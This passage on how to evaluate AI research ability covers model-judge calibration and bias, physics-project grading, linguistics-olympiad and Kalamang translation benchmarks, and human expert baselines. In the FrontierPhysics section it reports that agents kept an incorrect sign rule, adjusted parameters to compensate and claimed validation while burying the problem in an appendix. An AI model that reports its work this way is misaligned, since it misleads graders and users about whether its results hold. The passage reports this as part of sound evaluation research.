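
where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e$ is about 0.36, which gives a kappa of 0.52, usually described as moderate. The model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the individual doctors 70% of the time on average, so on this evidence it is about as good a marker as another doctor. But only 19 of the 129 facts in that sample were contradictions, so the evidence is thinnest for the errors that matter most.

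### Marking a whole project

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) graded entire research projects. Forty-two physicists turned their own past research into 56 tasks. The agent receives a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has ten hours to review the literature, choose a method, do the work and submit both numerical results and a paper. The original projects took the physicists an average of about 270 days.

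A program first checks the numbers. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol then reads the paper, the code and the record of the work, and applies a rubric written by the task's author. Some criteria are blockers, which the submission must meet. The others get a mark $s_i$ of 0, 1 or 2 and a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 10. If the numbers are right and every blocker is satisfied, the score is

$$100\times\frac{\sum w_i s_i}{2\sum w_i}.$$

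Otherwise the score is zero, as it would be for a well-written paper with a wrong number. In a task about chains of atoms, for example, the weights are 8 for the quality of an extrapolation, 5 for the synthesis of information and 2 for grounding in the literature. If these were the only criteria, an agent with marks of 2, 1 and 0 would score $100\times21/30=70$.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, passing 46 of 168 runs (27%). GPT-6 Astra passed 23% at its highest setting, but with only 56 tasks, that difference could easily be luck. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 46% of its runs, so the blockers removed about 40% of its numerically correct runs. The blockers also changed the ranking lower down, where Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right more often than Opus 5 (32% against 20%) but passed slightly less often.

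The non-blocking criteria had much less effect. Opus 5.5's average score over all runs was 26.0, and dividing this by its 27.4% pass rate gives an average of about 95 for the papers that passed. If nearly every passing paper gets nearly full marks, the scores can't be used to separate good papers from excellent ones.

The researchers then checked the grading by hand for 168 runs by Astra at a slightly lower setting. Nine runs had been wrongly marked as failures. In one, text-recognition software had dropped a minus sign from a correct result. In another, the task required a grid too large to compute in time. Correcting the nine raised the pass rate from 15% to 20%. All the corrections favoured the agent, perhaps because the reviewers' main job was to explain failures.

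The reviewers cited weak reasoning most often as a cause of failure, in 48% of the failed runs, followed by a lack of expert intuition in 34%. Mistakes in the physics were less common. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, the agents kept an incorrect sign rule, adjusted other parameters to compensate and claimed to have validated the model. The agents described the unresolved problem in an appendix, but a grader who read only the abstract would have missed it.

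The physicists' own papers scored 96% on the parts of the rubric that apply to papers. Like the 0.95 for Cochrane reviews, this shows that nearly full marks are possible. But each paper's author also wrote the criteria, and the score doesn't show how well a physicist would do in ten hours.

Grading that requires a pass on every criterion is also sensitive to small errors by the judge. Suppose a judge grades a flawless paper on 50 criteria and wrongly fails it on each one 1% of the time. If these errors are independent, the paper passes all 50 only $0.99^{50}\approx61\%$ of the time. Small shortfalls also added up in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers. Astra's papers met 97.8% of the criteria for research integrity, yet only 11 of its 15 met all of them. Across all the agents, 21 of 135 papers passed on integrity and none met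 every requirement. Evaluators should therefore publish both the share of criteria met and the share of papers that met them all.

### What goes wrong when the judge is a model

Some known biases of model judges concern presentation, including the order and length of answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 pairs of answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded answers with reworded repeats, and two weaker judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time. Newer models may be more consistent than these old ones, but it is still an easy precaution to present each pair in both orders, count only the verdicts that stay the same, and keep the answers to similar lengths.

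A judge may also favour work by its own family of models. You et al. had Opus 5.5 regrade runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had already graded. The Opus judge passed 26 of Astra's runs and the Sol judge passed 25. For Opus's own runs, the Opus judge passed 44 and the Sol judge passed 37. Eight of Opus's runs passed only with the Opus judge, and one passed only with the Sol judge. If the judges were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

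Comparing two judges can't show whether Opus is generous to itself and Sol is fair, or whether both favour their own family. The figures fit the first explanation, but they would also arise if each judge favoured its own family by three passes and Opus was more lenient by four passes in general. These effects would partly cancel on Astra's runs, leaving the Opus judge one pass ahead, and add up to a seven-pass lead on Opus's runs. Expert marks on the same runs could separate the two explanations.

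Running one judge repeatedly doesn't remove such a bias. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the papers from *Into the Unknown*, reports that GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times and the benchmark combined the verdicts. This reduces random variation, but not the effect of mistakes that Astra makes every time. Astra was also one of the nine agents being judged, and it ranked first. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case they checked, but about scientific quality in only about two-thirds. The four model judges of OpenProblemBench may also share errors if they were trained on similar text.

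Model judges seem to agree least with experts on the questions that matter most for theory building. Evans found only weak agreement between model judges and scientists about the novelty and promise of ideas. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than leading models. Such a model is useful for predicting what scientists will like, but it would presumably also learn their preference for ideas like their own.

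To calibrate a judge, experts first mark a random sample of answers, including some that the judge passed and some that it failed. The evaluator uses part of the sample to improve the judge's instructions and the rest to measure two quantities: $t$, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and $f$, the share of bad answers that it passes. The corrected pass rate is

$$\frac{\text{observed pass rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

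If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and passes 41% of a system's answers overall, the estimated share of good answers is $(0.41-0.20)/0.70=30\%$.

The judge's error rates have to be measured separately for each system. Suppose a second system is equally good, but its style leads the judge to pass 30% of its bad answers. Its observed pass rate will be 48%, and applying the first system's error rates would give an estimated true rate of 40% instead of 30%. The sample also has to be large enough. If experts mark only 20 bad answers from a system and the judge passes four, the true value of $f$ could be from about 6% to 44%.

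### Ideas that look better than they turn out

Even a perfectly calibrated judge of ideas measures only what experts think of an idea before anyone has tried it. Two studies of research on language models show how much difference trying an idea makes. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), had 49 researchers write proposals on set topics and a language model write others. All the proposals were put into the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their origin. The AI-generated ideas scored higher for novelty, at 5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale. The reviewers agreed with one another only a little more often than chance, so the comparison depends on averages over many reviews and is a poor guide to the novelty of any single idea.

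In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on several measures the human ideas scored slightly higher. Because the assignment was random, the drop can't be due to researchers picking the weaker AI ideas.

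The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the result may not hold for current systems. But it is good evidence that an idea's judged novelty and its value once carried out are different measurements. A proposal can sound original because nobody has tried it, and the reason nobody has tried it may become clear only weeks into the work. For theory synthesis, this is a reason to judge a proposal after someone has derived consequences from it.

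In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Authors may be hard on answers that differ from their own, but they are also best placed to notice when competent work has missed the point of the question.

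### Peer review as a grade

Acceptance by a journal does not prove that a paper is correct, although announcements sometimes cite it as proof of quality. In 2025 *Physics Letters B* published a paper by Steve Hsu, a physicist and AI entrepreneur. The paper, whose central idea came from GPT-5, proposes a way to check whether altered versions of quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on similar questions, concluded that the paper was wrong and warned of "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct".

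The mathematician Peter Woit called the paper nonsense in a blog post, *Theoretical Physics Slop*. Some commenters agree. One argues that the paper claims to show one thing but uses criteria for showing another. Another, signing as Sabine, calls "nonsense" somewhat harsh and doubts that Oppenheim meant it, though she says she hasn't read the paper in detail. She finds GPT quite good at physics now, but unoriginal and prone to guessing mathematics instead of doing it. The commenters dispute how harsh the verdict should be more than they defend the paper's argument.

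If the objection is right, the error is one that referees easily miss, because each step can be correct while the test they add up to is the wrong one. According to Woit, even Oppenheim took a while to find the problem. As a third commenter points out, five pages of correct mathematics on an obscure topic used to be good evidence that the author understood it. Referees who rely on that evidence will overrate AI-written papers.

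Peer review lacks most of the grading steps listed earlier. A few referees mark the paper, usually without a detailed rubric, and nobody publishes how well they agreed. Woit cites a report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI when they review papers, often against guidance, so an acceptance may partly depend on an uncalibrated model judge.

One accepted paper also doesn't show how AI compares with people, because journals publish wrong papers by humans too. An evaluator could compare the two by submitting matched human and AI papers to the same referees, with the editors' consent and the authors' names removed. Specialists would then spend much longer than the referees checking all the papers for errors, including those the referees rejected.

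## Testing whether a system can model several languages

Evaluators can use linguistics to test theory building on a small scale. A language's rules can be definite enough for an answer key, and a good puzzle takes minutes to solve instead of months. "Modelling" several languages may mean any of three abilities. A system may use the languages, by translating or holding a conversation. It may work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a page of examples. Or it may describe many languages within one framework, so that a few general principles, with different settings, yield the grammar of each.

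A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Most English speakers pronounce the plurals of *cat* and *dog* correctly but can't state the rule, and a linguist may write a good grammar of a language she speaks badly.

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished three levels of success that roughly match these abilities. A grammar is observationally adequate if it fits the recorded forms, which a bare list could do. It is descriptively adequate if it also captures what speakers know but cannot state, including how they would treat words nobody has recorded. A general theory of language is explanatorily adequate if it explains why a child who hears a limited sample of speech ends up with that grammar and not another one that fits the sample equally well.

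The third level corresponds to theory synthesis. A successful framework entails the grammar of each language and also new claims, such as which imaginable languages nobody will ever find.

### A puzzle in an invented language

In an invented language, the singulars and plurals of four nouns are *tap/tabi*, *kut/kudi*, *mik/migi* and *lap/lapi*. The solver has to give the singular of *nozi* and the plural of *rat*.

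Every plural ends in *-i*. In three of the pairs the last consonant also changes, from p to b, t to d or k to g. The vocal cords vibrate for b, d and g but not for p, t and k, a difference called voicing. The p of *lapi* stays a p even though it stands between two vowels, so a general rule that adds voicing between vowels can't explain the changes.

The guess works if we reverse it and assume that the stems are *tab*, *kud*, *mig* and *lap*, that the plural adds *-i*, and that consonants like b, d and g lose their voicing at the end of a word. The p in *lap* is already voiceless, so it doesn't change. These assumptions account for all eight forms.

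The stem of *nozi* is therefore *noz*, and its singular is *nos*. None of the four pairs contains a z, so the solver has to see that the rule applies to a class of sounds, not just three letter swaps. The plural of *rat* can't be predicted, because its stem could end in t, just as the stem of *lap* ends in p, or in d, as in *kud*. German has the same ambiguity, since *Rat* (advice) and *Rad* (wheel) sound identical and only their other forms tell them apart.

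| How the solver works | Singular of *nozi* | Plural of *rat* |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or removes *-i* and changes nothing else | *noz* | *rati* |
| Copies the letter swaps seen in most pairs | *noz*, since no pair has a z | *radi* |
| Finds the stems and the rule | *nos* | *rati* or *radi*; the data don't settle it |

The question about *rat* reveals more, because the confident answer *radi* looks reasonable and may even be true. A marking scheme should give credit only for naming both possibilities. The question can easily invite that answer by asking for all possible forms, as some olympiad problems do.

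A solver who knows Turkish would have an unfair advantage on this puzzle because the pattern would look familiar. The final *p* in *kitap*, the Turkish word for "book", changes to *b* when a vowel follows, as in *kitabı*. Most of the work in designing these tests goes into preventing such advantages.

### Olympiad problems and their controls

Linguistics olympiads for secondary-school pupils use puzzles like this one, usually made from real languages. *The Linguistics Olympiads* (2026) traces the olympiads to a competition in the Soviet Union in 1965. The setters avoid languages that contestants might know. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) counted 206 languages, including a few constructed ones such as Esperanto, in 235 problems from the United Kingdom's olympiad.

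LingOly, released in 2024, is a benchmark built from problems in the UK olympiad. It includes a control run in which the model gets the questions without the example sentences. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this control and found that GPT-4o still answered 8% of the questions correctly. For instance, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh because it had already learned Welsh.

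This control misses knowledge that helps only when the examples are visible. Someone who had forgotten most of their Turkish might fail our puzzle without the examples but solve it quickly with them. LingOly-TOO therefore alters the spelling as well. For each of 82 problems, experts worked out which letters they could swap without breaking the logic, and a program produced up to six altered versions. In the invented language, p and t can be swapped if b and d are too. *Tap/tabi* becomes *pat/padi*, and the reasoning stays the same. Swapping only b and m would change the plural of *tap* to *tami*, and the solver would no longer see a single rule. Without the examples, GPT-4o and another model got only 2–3% of the altered questions right.

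In the March 2026 version, GPT-5 did best on the altered problems, getting 48% of answers exactly right. Frontier models scored about 59% on problems in the original spelling. GPT-5 scored 31% on the hardest of five levels. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that four medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad estimated that a problem sheet at this level takes 75 minutes, compared with eight minutes at the easiest level.

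GPT-5's score fell to 29% when Khouja and colleagues scored each question only on the version the model did worst on. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. Some of the fall would happen anyway, since the worst of several attempts is usually below the average, but a solver who had found the rule should seldom fail just because the letters changed.

More computation helps somewhat. Garnham and Shareghi, in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?*, ran up to 32 copies of a model in parallel on one altered version of each problem. Each copy wrote out the rules before applying them, and the researchers then combined the answers. The score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, rose from 23.4% to 36.5%. Asking a model to pick the best of its own answers was ineffective, largely because checking an answer to these puzzles takes much the same analysis as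 finding it.

### Is it the language or the spelling?

Strange spelling might make a puzzle harder even for someone who doesn't know the language. To test this, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 monolingual English speakers, all with at least an undergraduate degree, 45 minutes to solve one of six fairly easy problems. They randomly assigned each person the original or altered spelling. Participants averaged 21.7% on the original versions and 16.0% on the altered ones. Random guessing would have scored 9%.

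So perhaps half of the 11-point gap between 59% and 48% comes from unfamiliarity, and the rest from knowledge of the languages. This estimate is rough, since half of the participants scored no better than chance, and two olympiad medallists who checked the altered problems found them solvable by the same steps and not significantly harder. It is also unclear how much the models' scores fall on the same six problems, because the paper gives two sets of averages. The scores fall from 45% to 37% in the main text and from 28% to 15% in an appendix, presumably for a different set of models.

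Garnham and Shareghi write that models do worse than an average human on the altered problems. If they mean the result in the appendix, the gap is one point, between the average of all the models tested and human novices. That result doesn't show how the best model compares with people who are good at these puzzles.

Other results give stronger evidence that models use knowledge of the languages. Changing the spelling lowered models' scores by 59 percentage points on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 57 on the Italian one, far more than on most problems from small languages. Memorised solutions don't explain the whole effect. Khouja and colleagues tested five problems from the 2025 olympiad before the problems appeared online, and changing the spelling lowered scores by a similar amount.

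### Gold in Bucharest

The best human comparison comes from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where 255 pupils from 46 countries had six hours to solve five problems. For *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the same problems before anyone had published them. Members of the olympiad's jury then marked five systems' solutions with the scheme they used for the pupils, without knowing which model had written each solution.

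Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points out of 100, which would have placed it fourth that year. The lowest gold-medal score was 70.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Two small systems from an open competition, limited to one modest graphics processor and 30 minutes of running time, scored within the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

This is a large change in a short time, though the results are not directly comparable. *Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues) collected 894 questions from earlier international olympiads, and every model tested scored below 25%. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx (2025) informally tried that year's problems and answered, in short, that it could not.

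Part of the credit is for stating the rules, not only for the final answers. Here the jury noticed that human solutions tend to give one compact analysis of the whole problem, while the models reasoned from one assignment to the next. In a problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini first explained the names of objects as doubled colour words. It gave the correct account when a later assignment asked directly how colour words are formed: some are themselves doubled forms and others are comparisons. None of the models identified a short *-a-* that marks part of the past tense in Komnzo, another language of the region, although some pupils did.

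The explanations contradict each other partly because the researchers prompted the models separately for each assignment. This less easily explains why the models missed the *-a-*. For theory synthesis, the explanations matter more than the translations, because a solver who needs a new explanation for every assignment doesn't have a theory of the language.

Automatic marking would have hidden much of this. Sánchez and colleagues also computed a score from exact matches and from chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters an answer shares with the correct one. This score ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury did, but gave the better of the small systems 19.8 points instead of 5.9. A question in LingOly-TOO shows how a wrong answer can have most of the right letters. The Ulwa word for iguana is *kahma*, and "your iguana", said to several people, is *kahmanama*, with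 *-mana-* inside the noun. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which has the wrong affix and puts it after the noun instead of inside it.

To see whether the models relied on what they already knew, the researchers gave seven of them the problems without the languages' names and background. Scores fell slightly on average, but the change could be due to chance. The exception was Yélî Dnye, where scores fell by 5.8 points because the name gives away part of an answer (*dnye* means "language"). The researchers conclude that prior knowledge doesn't significantly help. This is a fair reading of the averages, but the evidence for any one model is weak. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the data are compatible with anything from a 16-point loss to a 4-point gain.

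The test compares AI with gifted teenagers rather than professional linguists, on five problems from a single year. Each problem concerns one language, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a system could describe several languages within one framework.

### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to translate it from a linguist's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and 375 sentence pairs (*Cartridges*, 2025). The best model at the time scored 44.7 on the chrF scale when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a human learner.

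The only human learner was Tanzer himself, who had studied the same materials. He wasn't fluent, and the grammar was written for linguists rather than language learners. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) add that he could have learned from the test sentences as he went along, and that each translation direction had only 50 short, easy sentences. They also object that Google's Gemini team later asked him to rate both the model's translations and his own. MTOB's human score therefore shows what one motivated person can do, but it doesn't represent linguists in general.

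Aycock and colleagues then tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of the grammar, gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for whole words and their order.

| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---:|---:|
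| Neither part of the book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's examples make up less than a fifth of its text but account for nearly all the benefit. The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but this gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word glosses. Most of the variation in scores comes from how many of the words in the test sentences appear in the prompt. That would also explain why the book's explanations help at all on their own, since they quote Kalamang words.

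A human reader would probably use the book's explanations more than Gemini did. In the invented language, someone who reads that final consonants lose their voicing can work out *nos* without having to infer the rule from examples. Gemini seems to have relied mostly on the book's translated examples.

The model used grammar slightly better in tasks about grammar. The researchers asked it to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with its words scrambled, and to label the meaningful parts of words. Instead of the book's explanations, they gave it a summary of the language's features, such as word order, from Grambank, a database that describes many languages using the same list of questions. Adding this summary to the examples improved the choice between sentences by up to three percentage points. It raised labelling accuracy only from 45.4% to 46.1%, a gain too small to support a strong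 conclusion.

Later work qualifies the negative result. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) cites evidence that grammatical rules improve translation once someone rewrites them in a structured form. According to *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), finding the right rule in the book remains a bottleneck, and models also struggle to apply complicated rules. *Speaking of Language* (2026) calls the best translations into English from languages like Kalamang "almost usable". The experiment that separated examples from explanations used a small model from 2024, so it needs repeating on current models. However, those models may have been trained on the book and data, which are openly available.

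Even perfect translation in MTOB would not show that a system can work out a language's grammar, because a linguist has already done the field work, found the rules and written them down. A test of theory building would give the system recordings and sentences and require it to produce the grammar.

### Drawing trees and finding sound rules

*Large Linguistic Models* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, 2023) comes closer to this by testing whether models can reason about language as linguists do. The February 2025 version compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1.

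In one task the model gets an ambiguous sentence and has to separate its readings. "She saw the man with the telescope" is a standard example, because either she used the telescope or he was carrying it. The model then draws a tree diagram for each reading, attaching "with the telescope" to "saw" in one and to "the man" in the other. Other tasks test whether the model can identify kinds of recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind, and add another layer. An example of recursion is "the cat that chased the rat that ate the cheese". The researchers also gave the models sets of words from invented sound systems and asked for the rules, as in our puzzle.

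They report that o1 vastly outperformed the other three models and could correctly analyse both sentences and sounds. They suggest that it may be the first language model able to reason about language as well as use it, and speculate that this is because it works step by step before it answers. The study consists of preliminary case studies and has no human score for comparison. All four models are now old, so a failure by o1 would be weak evidence about current systems, but its successes are still evidence that AI can do this kind of analysis.

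Like invented laws of physics, invented sound systems can still follow familiar rules, such as final devoicing, which introductory textbooks cover. To rule out recall, an evaluator should include some rules that linguists have never recorded in a real language.

The tree diagrams have a different limitation. Linguists disagree about how to draw them, and the models drew trees that are correct within popular approaches to syntax. That takes skill, but applying an existing approach is closer to calculation than to theory building.

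### A test for the framework itself

The Grambank database offers an intermediate step. Trained linguists have read grammars and answered the database's questions about many languages, including nearly 100 questions about Kalamang. A system could answer the same questions from raw sentences in a newly documented language, and a program could compare its answers with the linguists'. This would test whether the system can describe a new language in terms that apply to many. But the database's makers have already chosen the questions, and deciding what to ask is a large part of building a framework.

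An evaluator could test this by inventing ten languages that share a few hidden principles. The system gets plenty of data from eight of them and has to write one description that covers all eight. It then gets only a few words from each of the other two and has to predict more words. For comparison, the same system also makes these predictions without having seen the first eight languages. The evaluator then measures how much the description improved the predictions.

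Suppose that each of the eight languages either keeps or loses the voicing of consonants at the end of a word, and that voicing changes nowhere else. The system then sees one pair from a ninth language, *gub/gubi*. The b stays voiced at the end of *gub*, so this language must keep voicing. If it also has a singular *rat*, the stem must end in t and the plural must be *rati*. Nobody could work out the plural in our original puzzle, but here the framework and a single pair of words are enough, which is close to what Chomsky asked of a general theory.

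The test should give separate marks for predicting what can't occur in a language. Linguists have described many languages that remove voicing at the ends of words and few, if any, that add it there. A framework that allows both equally fits the known languages but misses this asymmetry. Comparative linguists could take the same test, and they would be a much better benchmark than pupils or people who happen to speak many languages.

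Like invented worlds, invented languages are tidier than real ones. Linguists dispute many of the principles of real languages, and a model's training data probably includes those disputes. The strongest version of the test would therefore use real languages documented after the model's training ended.

### How many languages people know

Polyglots are the natural comparison for the first ability, using languages. In a European Union survey published in 2012, 54% of people said they could hold a conversation in at least one foreign language, 25% in at least two and 10% in at least three. People who know ten or more languages are so rare that researchers recruit them one at a time. A brain-imaging study that Malik-Moraleda and colleagues published in 2024 included 34 polyglots, 16 of whom reported at least ten languages. Claims of higher numbers rest largely on reputation. Admirers credited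 Giuseppe Mezzofanti, a nineteenth-century cardinal, with several dozen languages, based mostly on his conversations with visitors.

Almost all these figures are self-reports or impressions, and they depend on whether knowing a language means being able to order a meal or follow a lecture. Learning Danish after Swedish takes far less effort than learning Korean, though each adds one language to the count. People also forget languages they don't practise, so someone may have known twenty over a lifetime but be able to use only eight now. People who are famous for how many languages they know also have a reason to apply a loose standard.

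People are also not always good judges of how well they are doing. Among Khouja and colleagues' 172 participants, there was almost no correlation (0.006) between how hard they found a puzzle and how well they scored. This is a reason to prefer a test of language ability to a questionnaire, although judging a puzzle is different from judging one's own Portuguese.

A developer's list of supported languages has the same defect. Translation quality can decline gradually from one language to another, and no score marks the point at which a system starts to know a language. In Aycock and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash translated into English without a grammar book. It scored 65.2 from Nepali and 41.3 from Guarani on the same set of sentences, and 12.7 from Kalamang on a different set.

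A fair way to count the languages that people and systems can use would be to give both the same graded examination in every language they are said to know, within a few weeks, with outside examiners and a pass mark fixed in advance. Current models would almost certainly pass in more languages than any individual. But the results would show only how many languages each can use, not how well each understands the ways languages differ. A linguist who speaks two languages may understand those differences far better than someone who can chat in twenty.

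## Choosing and testing the human experts

Comparing an AI system with human experts also tests the experts, and either test can be flawed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes common problems with human baselines, many of them drawn from a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues. Developers have claimed scores "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. Samples are often too small for a reliable score, and the people recruited may be unrepresentative. Some evaluators also shorten the test for the humans to save money, which makes their scores harder to compare with the AI system's.

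### Whom the claim is about

*STREAM* and Burnell's group at Google DeepMind disagree about which people AI should be compared with. Burnell and colleagues chose a representative sample of adults to capture the full range of human ability, and they require an upper secondary education because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people mostly gain through schooling and adult life. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM* says experts will often be the most informative baseline, since people commonly treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence.

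Most of this dispute disappears once the evaluator says which claim the score has to support.

| People tested | Claim that a higher AI score supports |
|---|---|
| Representative adults | The system outperforms most adults at this task |
| Physicists from any field | It outperforms a typical physicist working outside their speciality |
| Specialists, each on problems from their own field | It outperforms the people who would normally do this work |
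| The best few specialists for each problem | It may exceed the best human performance |

A representative sample of the general public suits language puzzles, because solvers need no training in linguistics. The general public is too broad a population for a task such as quantum gravity, where the few people who score well above zero will be those who work in the field.

### Defining and checking expertise

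A useful definition of an expert lists criteria that can be verified. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience. It also required at least a year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of programming in Python, and checked CVs. *Xpertbench* (2026) screens its contributors more strictly, requiring them to pass an examination in their subject and complete a trial task. An evaluator could screen test-takers in the same way, but if the examination closely resembles the test, the baseline will represent people who are good at such tests. It helps to report how many candidates failed the screening.

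A doctorate is too loose a criterion for expertise in theoretical physics, because most physicists lack the skills for something like the Page time problem. Using it produces a weak baseline that an AI system can beat easily, but a stricter criterion leaves almost nobody to test.

Before participants see the problems, the evaluator can record how close each participant's research is to each problem. If participants score 60% on problems near their own work and 15% on the rest, an overall average of 30% doesn't reflect their performance on either set, so the evaluator should report both figures.

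People who helped make the test shouldn't take it. Newcomers are also useful because they notice faults in the test. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office work in banking, consulting and law, experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch and found minor problems in 10% of those.

### How many people

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Uniphore, had two people attempt each task as a human baseline. Its seven tasks are not about physics. In each, a system has to find out what a business wants and build an AI agent that does it. Neither person had written the task, and both had a soft limit of four hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the better attempt at each task averaged 0.66 and the weaker one 0.49. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.54, above the weaker attempts but slightly below the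 overall human average of 0.58.

Two attempts are too few to measure human performance well on a single task. On the task of turning customer calls into structured records, the two people scored 0.45 and 0.74, and the usual 95% interval calculated from those scores is wider than the whole scale. If the attempts were independent, pooling the differences between attempts across all seven tasks gives the overall human average a margin of about ±0.08. The agent's score of 0.54 is inside that range, so we can't tell from this baseline whether people or the agent did better.

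Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for eight tasks in *TasteVal*, with at least two people on each task. The test measures how well a researcher designs AI experiments and interprets the results. They took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline and found that Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15–4.37).

Matching the best expert attempt is harder than matching a typical one, and it gets harder as more experts take part. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two people scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54. An evaluator could therefore make the same system look worse by hiring more experts, or better by hiring fewer.

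*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) times people on office tasks. To save money, it adds a third person only when the slower of the first two takes more than 1.3 times as long as the faster. This works when most pairs agree. But if we apply the same ratio to the scores of Srivastava's participants, five of the seven tasks would need a third person, and theory problems would probably need one at least as often.

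### What 200 expert-days buy

If 20 experts each attempt ten problems, and each problem takes an eight-hour day, the total is 1,600 hours of work. At $119 an hour, the average pay in Jaffe and Sherburn's costings, the experts alone would cost about $190,000.

The evaluator could instead give each expert a sample of the problems. How much precision this loses depends on why scores vary. Let scores run from 0 to 100, and assume that experts differ in general ability with a standard deviation of 15 points. Assume also that a given expert's result on a given problem varies by a further 30 points, because people happen to know the right trick or don't. If $E$ experts each do $k$ problems, and every problem goes to the same number of people, the standard error of the overall human average is

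$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{E}+\frac{30^2}{Ek}}.$$

The 95% margins are 1.96 times the standard errors.

| Design | Expert-days | Pay | Margin, overall average | Margin, one problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 experts, all 10 problems | 200 | $190,000 | ±7.8 | ±15 |
| 20 experts, 3 problems each | 60 | $57,000 | ±10.0 | ±27 |
| 6 experts, all 10 problems | 60 | $57,000 | ±14.2 | ±27 |
| 60 experts, 1 problem each | 60 | $57,000 | ±8.5 | ±27 |
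| 20 experts, 1 problem each | 20 | $19,000 | ±14.7 | ±46 |

Giving each expert three problems instead of ten saves 70% of the pay and increases the margin of error on the overall average only from 7.8 to 10.0 points. Cutting the number of experts to six saves the same amount but reduces precision much more, because individual differences in ability average out less. Giving 60 experts one problem each would be nearly as precise as the full design, but in a small subfield, recruiting 60 experts may be harder than raising $190,000.

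Giving each expert only some of the problems loses more precision if the evaluator cares about particular problems, where the margin of error nearly doubles. It also makes the experts harder to compare with one another, since someone who drew three hard problems will look weak. This matters when placing a model's score within the human distribution. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in games, avoids this difficulty by having 50 people do all 24 tasks, which is feasible when the participants need no special training and earn 25 yuan an hour.

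An evaluator should also work out beforehand how small a gap between the model and the experts the study can detect. If the model's score is treated as exact, the 200-day design has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points, and the 60-day design has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 14. If the true gap is smaller, the study will probably be inconclusive.

These calculations assume that any expert can attempt any problem. But a specialist in black holes may be unable to start on a problem about electrons in a crystal, and her result would mostly measure how far the problem is from her field. If the ten problems come from ten fields, each with two specialists, the last row of the table applies, and the results support a rough claim about the whole set but hardly any claim about a single problem. The evaluator has to match experts to problems before the experts read them,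 because people who choose afterwards tend to pick problems they can already see how to solve.

### Recruiting and paying them

Experts from one research group share methods and blind spots, so 20 of them may be equivalent to far fewer than 20 independent experts. Volunteers also differ from those who decline. They may be younger, have more free time or hold stronger opinions about AI. Comparing the two groups by career stage and publications would reveal some of these differences, provided the evaluator keeps a record of everyone invited.

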